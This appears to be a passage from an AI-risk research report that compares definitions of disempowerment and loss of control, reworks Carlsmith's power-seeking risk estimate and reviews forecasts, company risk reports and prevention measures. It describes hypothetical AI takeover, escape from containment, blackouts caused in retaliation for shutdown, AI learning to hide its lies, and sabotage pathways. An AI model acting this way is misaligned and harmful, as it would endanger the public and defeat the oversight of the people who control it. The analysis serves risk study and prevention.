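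In its surveys, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Extinction counts here whether or not an AI survives. Permanent collapse should probably count too, because "similarly" refers to how permanent and severe the outcome is, regardless of who gains. But researchers who took "disempowerment" to mean losing power to someone else would have excluded collapse, and the answers don't show which researchers read it that way.

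The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The term refers to control of the AI, whereas Chin and colleagues are concerned with control of the things people care about. People can lose either one without the other. When an AI burns out grid equipment and gives back the controls ten minutes later, as in an earlier example, people easily regain control of the AI but still have no electricity. If an AI escaped to hidden servers and spent its time playing chess against itself, it would be beyond anyone's control, but people would run the world much as before.

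*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control more narrowly, requiring that there be "no clear path to regaining control". This is hard to apply to an AI that has destroyed itself, since there is nothing left to control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, under which an operator has lost control if they can't prevent or limit unintended outcomes, or can't return the system to a safe state. That definition would cover the ten-minute attack if the AI went beyond its authorised limits. But broad definitions can also include trivial cases. *Signals in the Noise* notes that a chatbot getting around a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event.

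### Five cases

| Case | Disempowerment, relational meaning | Disempowerment, absolute meaning | Existential catastrophe, by Ord's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, with the AI also destroyed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collapse, with recovery after 300 years | No | Yes, but not permanently | No |
| Permanent collapse | No | Yes | Yes |
| A standing threat that humans obey | Yes | Only if the AI demands a lot | Only if it locks in a terrible future |
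| A failed takeover that kills a billion people | No | No, if the survivors' societies still work | No |

Although extinction would leave nobody to lack power, Bales thinks it would plausibly be a form of disempowerment called disenfranchisement, since people who don't exist generally don't influence anything. Bales describes disenfranchisement both as AIs playing the key role in civilisation's development instead of humans, and as humans having no influence over it. Both descriptions fit a takeover, but only the second fits a catastrophe that kills all humans and AIs.

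Sienicki and Sienicki treat the permanent loss of human agency as a broad category that can overlap with extinction, and the disempowerment of people who are still alive as a narrower case within it.

A collapse that lasts 300 years takes up the whole lives of about twelve generations. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* would classify it as endurable, because people eventually recover. But nobody living through it would know that recovery was coming. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove a collapse is permanent, so for 300 years a temporary collapse and a permanent one might look the same.

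If the chance of recovery was even on the day of the collapse, humanity lost about half the expected value of its future that day and regained it later. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define such catastrophes by how things turn out or by humanity's prospects at the time. If we go by prospects and count halving them as drastic enough, this collapse was an existential catastrophe that humanity happened to survive and reverse.

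In the standing threat case, an AI will black out several continents if anyone switches it off, so people leave it running for decades. It dominates them even if it never asks for anything else. But if it demands only one data centre, people can still hold elections, build hospitals and send probes to Mars, just as many countries have governed themselves for decades within range of a rival's nuclear missiles.

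Carlsmith discusses a similar case, in which an AI controls weapons so powerful that fighting it would be ruinous. Carlsmith thinks people might then share power with the AI rather than lose it entirely. The situation would already be dire, and it might not be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would have reason to keep gaining power. Whether people are disempowered in absolute terms could therefore change from no to yes over the years, even if the AI never carried out its threat.

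A failed takeover that killed a billion people would leave more than seven billion alive, with no AI in charge. If their governments and farms still worked, humanity would not be disempowered in either sense, even though the attempt would probably be the deadliest event in history. It would still be a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because people would have suffered enormous losses to regain control. A measure of AI risk that counted only permanent disempowerment would leave out those billion deaths.

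### Whether the dispute is only about a word

If two people agree on every fact about the villagers and disagree only about whether to call them disempowered, they may seem to have nothing left to argue about.

Bales discusses a similar case, in which people keep a flourishing civilisation on Earth while AIs take over the rest of the galaxy. Some would deny that this disempowers humanity. Bales replies that it is hard to separate the meaning of "disempowerment" from a judgement about the outcome, because the worse it is for humans to have no say in the rest of the galaxy, the more reasonable it is to call them disempowered. By that standard, it is much more reasonable to call the villagers disempowered than the people who still have the Earth.

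The objection is right that the choice of word changes nothing for the villagers. But forecasters, developers and lawmakers have to choose their terms before any catastrophe happens, and those terms affect what people estimate and what they must prove and report.

Suppose two forecasters both see a 4% chance of lasting AI rule and a 1% chance of permanent ruin with no AI left. They are asked how likely AI is to disempower humanity permanently. One answers 4%, and the other answers 5% because they count ruin as disempowerment. They appear to disagree, and averaging their answers gives 4.5%, which neither of them believes. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that estimates can't be combined directly if they rest on different definitions of the outcome. Asking about AI rule and permanent ruin separately would solve the problem.

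Definitions also affect which evidence researchers collect. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control broadly enough to include an AI that is unpredictable but isn't seeking power, yet it assesses the evidence only for power-seeking. A forecaster who relied on it could easily mistake the lack of evidence about other cases for evidence that they are unlikely.

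The choice matters even more for a safety case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A developer might have to show that its AI couldn't disempower humanity. On the relational meaning, it could do this by showing that its AI could never rule, using Heninger's argument that AIs depend on people.

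Under the absolute meaning, that argument would show very little, because an AI that can't keep running without people may still be able to ruin them. The developer would have to limit the damage the AI could do before anyone stopped it, for example by keeping regional grids separate and requiring human approval for dangerous commands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions safety cases meant to show that models are unlikely to subvert control measures. Such a safety case wouldn't be enough for an AI that operators have already authorised to run the grids, because the AI could wreck them without subverting any control measures.

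Laws and official codes vary in the same way. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An AI that overloads a continent's power lines by mistake might still obey every instruction, including one to shut down, in which case the disaster would not fit this description.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk partly by the amount of harm, which must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The AI does not have to gain power, but the incident must be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition would probably cover an AI that broke into power grids for revenge, but it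 might not cover one that accidentally ruined a grid it was allowed to run, however many people died.

Emergency planners face a similar choice about whether such ruin counts as loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and bases its response framework on whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If the AI had shut itself down along with the grids, there would be no AI to regain control of, and responders would mostly need transformers, fuel and food.

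## How these cases change estimates of risk

In 2021, Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The estimate multiplies six probabilities, each of which takes the earlier steps as given:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Destruction without gain can happen even if several of these steps never do.

| Step | Probability | Destruction that can happen without it |
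|---|---|---|
| Developers become able to build highly capable AIs that plan and understand what power would get them | 65% | Disasters caused by simpler agents |
| Developers have strong incentives to build them | 80% | The same |
| AIs that would seek power are much easier to build than AIs that wouldn't, and still look attractive to use | 40% | Disasters caused by AIs that don't seek power |
| Some of these AIs seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | An AI wrecking grids that it already runs |
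| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | All of it, if disempowerment means losing power to an AI |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

An AI that ruins the electricity grids its operators gave it to run, through recklessness or by mistake, adds nothing to Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which covers only catastrophes from power-seeking. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit every step of his argument. But in a footnote he excludes catastrophes from misalignment without power-seeking, so these need a separate branch in the estimate.

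Some destructive AIs are harder to classify. An AI that breaks into other companies' grids and permanently ruins humanity belongs in the 5% under the absolute meaning of disempowerment but in the new branch under the relational one, so a forecaster has to choose a meaning before adding anything.

The 5% is also out of date. Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% in May 2022, without publishing new probabilities for the six steps. Developers now sell agents that plan and carry out long projects, so the first two probabilities look too low. Setting both to 1 and keeping the other four gives 9.9%. In 2021, Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the steps produced totals from about 1% to about 40%. The examples below keep the original 5% because Carlsmith published the probability of each step behind it.

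### Adding a branch

Imagine a 3% chance that an AI causes an event that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves no AI in control, and a 5% chance that such an event proves permanent. Both numbers are purely illustrative. The branch then adds

0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015,

or 0.15 percentage points, to existential risk. A tenth of humanity is about 830 million people, so the expected number of deaths is 3% of that, or about 25 million.

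An AI takeover would probably kill more people. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. If the chance of takeover is 5%, this implies about 208 million expected deaths. Including the cases in this report therefore raises the estimated existential risk by only 3%, but expected deaths by 12%. People who care mainly about the distant future could reasonably treat that increase as negligible, but it is too large to ignore for people who care mainly about those alive today.

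The 5% chance of permanence is the least well-supported number here. For reasons given earlier, losing a tenth of the population might well leave civilisation on much the same course. If the chance is only 1%, the branch adds 0.03 percentage points of existential risk, but expected deaths stay the same.

Rarer and deadlier events could matter just as much. For example, an event that kills 90% of people might have a 0.3% chance of happening and, if it happened, a 50% chance of being permanent. It would add the same 0.15 percentage points to the probability of a permanent catastrophe, and about 22 million expected deaths. A single probability of "catastrophe" that covered both kinds of event would hide that the rarer kind is a tenth as likely to happen but ten times as likely to be permanent.

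### Disasters that come before a takeover is possible

Because wrecking a power grid takes much less ability than running the world afterwards, destruction without gain could become possible years before takeover does.

The total risk depends on the gap between when AIs could cause such a disaster and when they could take over. If they could cause one from 2028 but could not take over until 2038, a 0.3% chance each year would add up to about 3% over the decade. If the gap lasted only three years, the total would be just under 1%. Faster progress would shorten the gap, but it might also raise the yearly risk by giving operators less time to learn what their systems do.

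Forecasters tend to expect a smaller disaster by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a strong record of short-term predictions. The median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters thought it had a 50% chance of happening by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031.

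They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. An infrastructure error is a smaller version of the plain error from the first section, but the difference in scale matters a great deal, because 830 million deaths is more than 16 million times the survey's threshold. The cyberattacks could also be ones that people order.

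### What an early disaster would do to later risk

A disaster would change the chance of a later takeover, and might lower it by frightening people into action. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and perhaps to worldwide bans on some systems if they are frightening enough. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, probably by more than was wise. A large enough blackout could also halt AI development without any new law, by shutting down data centres and chip factories.

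Governments are already willing to intervene without a catastrophe. Experts and superforecasters in the 2026 survey gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this didn't count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

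Carlsmith thinks it would be too optimistic to rely on "warning shots", meaning early misbehaviour by AIs weak enough to control. Developers may fix only the behaviour they saw. If they penalise an AI for lying, for example, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect. More capable AIs will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so warnings may become rarer while the problem remains. And some developers may carry on regardless. Emissions similarly kept rising, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in the 1980s.

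In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Carlsmith lists breaking out of containment among the behaviours that should alarm people when they appear in early systems.

The lesson people draw would also depend on the cause. After a blackout caused by faulty control software, operators would probably test software more carefully, which does little to stop an AI that hides its intentions. A blackout that an AI caused in retaliation for a shutdown would be much better evidence about the risk of takeover, because it would show that an AI was willing to fight people. But investigators might not be able to tell which had happened.

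A disaster could instead make takeover more likely. An AI that wants power may behave well for years because it expects people to catch it if it misbehaves. Carlsmith suggests this could change if other misaligned systems disrupted civilisation badly enough. Governments without working communications would struggle to monitor data centres, and people desperate to restore the water supply might give the remaining AIs more control than they otherwise would. But the disaster might also destroy the factories and power plants an AI would need to rule.

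In the illustration, these later effects are as large as the direct one. If the disaster reduced the later risk of takeover from 5% to zero, total existential risk would fall by 3% of 5 points, or 0.15 points, which would cancel the 0.15 points from permanent ruin. If the disaster doubled the later risk instead, it would add another 0.15 points. So even the direction of the branch's effect on total existential risk is uncertain, although the 25 million expected deaths remain in either case.

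Smaller disasters might affect takeover risk more because they are much more likely. If the event that experts gave a 62% chance came before any takeover and reduced the later risk by a tenth, from 5% to 4.5%, overall risk would fall by about 0.31 percentage points. Small disasters could also prevent large ones. Some forecasters doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected earlier incidents to lead to protective rules.

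### Counting failed takeovers only once

A failed takeover can cause the same damage as destruction from which the AI gains nothing, so forecasters can easily count it twice or not at all. The first four of Carlsmith's steps have a combined probability of 13.5%. In 60% of those cases, or 8.1% overall, power-seeking does more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, but doesn't permanently disempower humanity. Failed takeovers belong in that 8.1%, along with lesser crimes such as theft on a huge scale, and their victims are not counted in either the 5% or the new branch.

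Greenblatt's estimate that half of humanity would die in a takeover includes some deaths from these catastrophes, because it counts failed attempts that come before a successful one. Greenblatt thinks such deaths are more likely if there are many rogue AIs. But the estimate applies only to futures in which some AI eventually succeeds, so it leaves out all the deaths in futures where every attempt fails.

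Suppose an AI kills 100 million people in a failed bid for power in 2035, and a different AI takes over in 2040. Greenblatt's half already includes these deaths, so a forecaster who also put them under destruction without gain would count them twice. If no AI ever takes over, the forecaster needs a separate entry for deaths from failed takeovers. The deaths belong under destruction without gain only if the killing served no purpose in the bid.

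### What existing forecasts include

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. They gave separate forecasts for catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, meaning a human population below 5,000. The median expert on AI gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction by AI. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

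Both groups therefore expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. Subtracting the median for extinction from the median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of that risk, about 9% for the experts and 1.75% for the superforecasters. This remainder includes human misuse and takeovers that leave many people alive, as well as destruction without gain. The illustrative 3% would fit within the experts' remainder but not the superforecasters'.

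The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. One of the institute's employees thought this probably affected experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested them. A smaller follow-up in 2023 brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The institute reported that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

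The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey updates the catastrophe figures. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert sees a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the chance is 10%. In the second scenario, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all risk of a catastrophe this size to AI. These figures include catastrophes from which an AI gains nothing, but the institute didn't ask what share of the catastrophes would leave an AI in control.

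The latest large survey of AI researchers, carried out by AI Impacts in 2023, asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 responses. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that framing the question this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Researchers still use the survey as a benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the same question to 241 language models, and almost all of their answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause. These answers aren't independent evidence, since the models learned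 from human writing about the subject.

Answers like these are far too imprecise to reveal a branch that adds 0.15 percentage points. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI in general was 5%. A different group of respondents gave a median of 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI. The outcome can't be more likely from one AI-related cause than from AI in general, so the difference must come from the wording or from who answered.

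Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to asking about particular causes. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks, read each other's reasons and revised their answers. They gave "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations added no new safeguards. But that category combines harm from malicious people, from misaligned AI and from plain failure, which a forecaster would need to separate. Two other categories cover an AI's pursuit of its own goals and its unreliability, so a single blackout could fit under all three.

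These categories overlap so much that adding up their probabilities would be misleading. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other six more than 5%. If these were all separate events, the experts would be expecting more than two catastrophes by 2030. The threshold for a catastrophe is also much lower than in the other surveys. Axios summarised the 21.5% as a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but a loss of $100 billion would count even if nobody died.

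| Estimate | Outcome | Probability | Does it include destruction without gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Over 10% | Only where the AI sought power |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% (superforecasters), 12% (experts) | Yes |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (experts) | Only the most extreme cases |
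| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% (median) | Extinction yes, collapse unclear |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% | Yes, mixed with misuse |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | Yes |

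### What companies check for

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described eight pathways from a model's sabotage to a catastrophe. They include sabotaging research at other AI developers, sabotaging decisions within major governments, weakening safety research, hiding flaws in code and escaping the company's control. Most of the eight pathways would do their worst damage later, by helping future AIs or corrupting important decisions. None is specifically about an AI wrecking infrastructure that a customer has put it in charge of, although the report also has a section on other pathways.

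In a pilot report on its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic (2025) found strong evidence against harm that would require the model to carry out a long plan reliably while avoiding detection, but was less reassured about harm from "one-off actions". An AI would need a long plan to take power, but one that already runs a power grid might be able to cause a catastrophe with a single command.

Anthropic has since become slightly more concerned about misalignment in general. The company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on its next report.

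### Prevention when the motive is unknown

The deals and legal rights discussed earlier can deter an AI only if it has something to lose. They might work on an AI that would otherwise retaliate, if people make the offer early enough. They might even work on an AI that doesn't care about surviving, if people can offer some progress towards its goal. Greenblatt expects impatient AIs to be more willing than patient ones to accept deals, so an AI facing replacement next month might settle for a modest payment now. But no offer can deter an AI that believes its software update is safe.

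Better training could help with recklessness, retaliation and destructive goals, because all three come from what an AI values. It can't prevent every error by an AI whose values are already good. Limits on access work in all of these cases, because they can stop an AI from sending a command that burns out a transformer, whether it would have done so deliberately or by mistake.

If the illustrative 3% is made up of 0.5 points for retaliation, 0.5 for survival-indifferent goals and 2 for recklessness and error, deals that prevented half of the retaliation would save about 2 million expected lives. Limits on access that prevented a third of all the disasters would save about 8 million. Spare equipment and food stores that halved the death toll would save about 12 million, even though they prevented no attacks. A different division could change the order. If the whole 3% came from retaliation,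 deals that prevented half of it would save as many lives as the spare equipment and food. The forecasters expect infrastructure errors to be a leading cause of smaller AI disasters, which is some reason to rank errors high but weak evidence about the largest disasters.

Operators connect AIs to grids because the AIs are useful there, so limiting access gives up some of that usefulness. The people who lose out may not be those who would suffer in a blackout. The experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave most of the responsibility for preventing harm to developers and governments. They also thought that even with cost-effective safeguards, dangerous capabilities would have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

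The experts named information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. MIT's list of definitions puts utilities in the same category as shops, warehouses and transport, so it's impossible to tell from the ratings how exposed the experts thought power grids were. A planner who relied on the ratings could easily underrate the risk to power grids, whose failure would do the most to shut down other sectors.

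Preparing for blackouts also helps if no AI disaster occurs. Storms, solar flares and human attackers can damage the same equipment. Even in the fast-progress scenario, the median expert attributed about a third of catastrophic risk this century to causes other than AI. These preparations are much less useful against an AI that has taken over, because it could attack again after every repair. Limits on an AI's access help whether or not it seeks power, because an AI that wants to rule also has to gain control of something first.

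How operators make grids resilient could also affect takeover risk. Robots that repaired power lines without human help would shorten a blackout, but they would weaken Heninger's argument that an AI would harm itself by killing the people who keep it running. Spare transformers, manual switches and trained repair crews would also shorten a blackout, while leaving the AI dependent on people.
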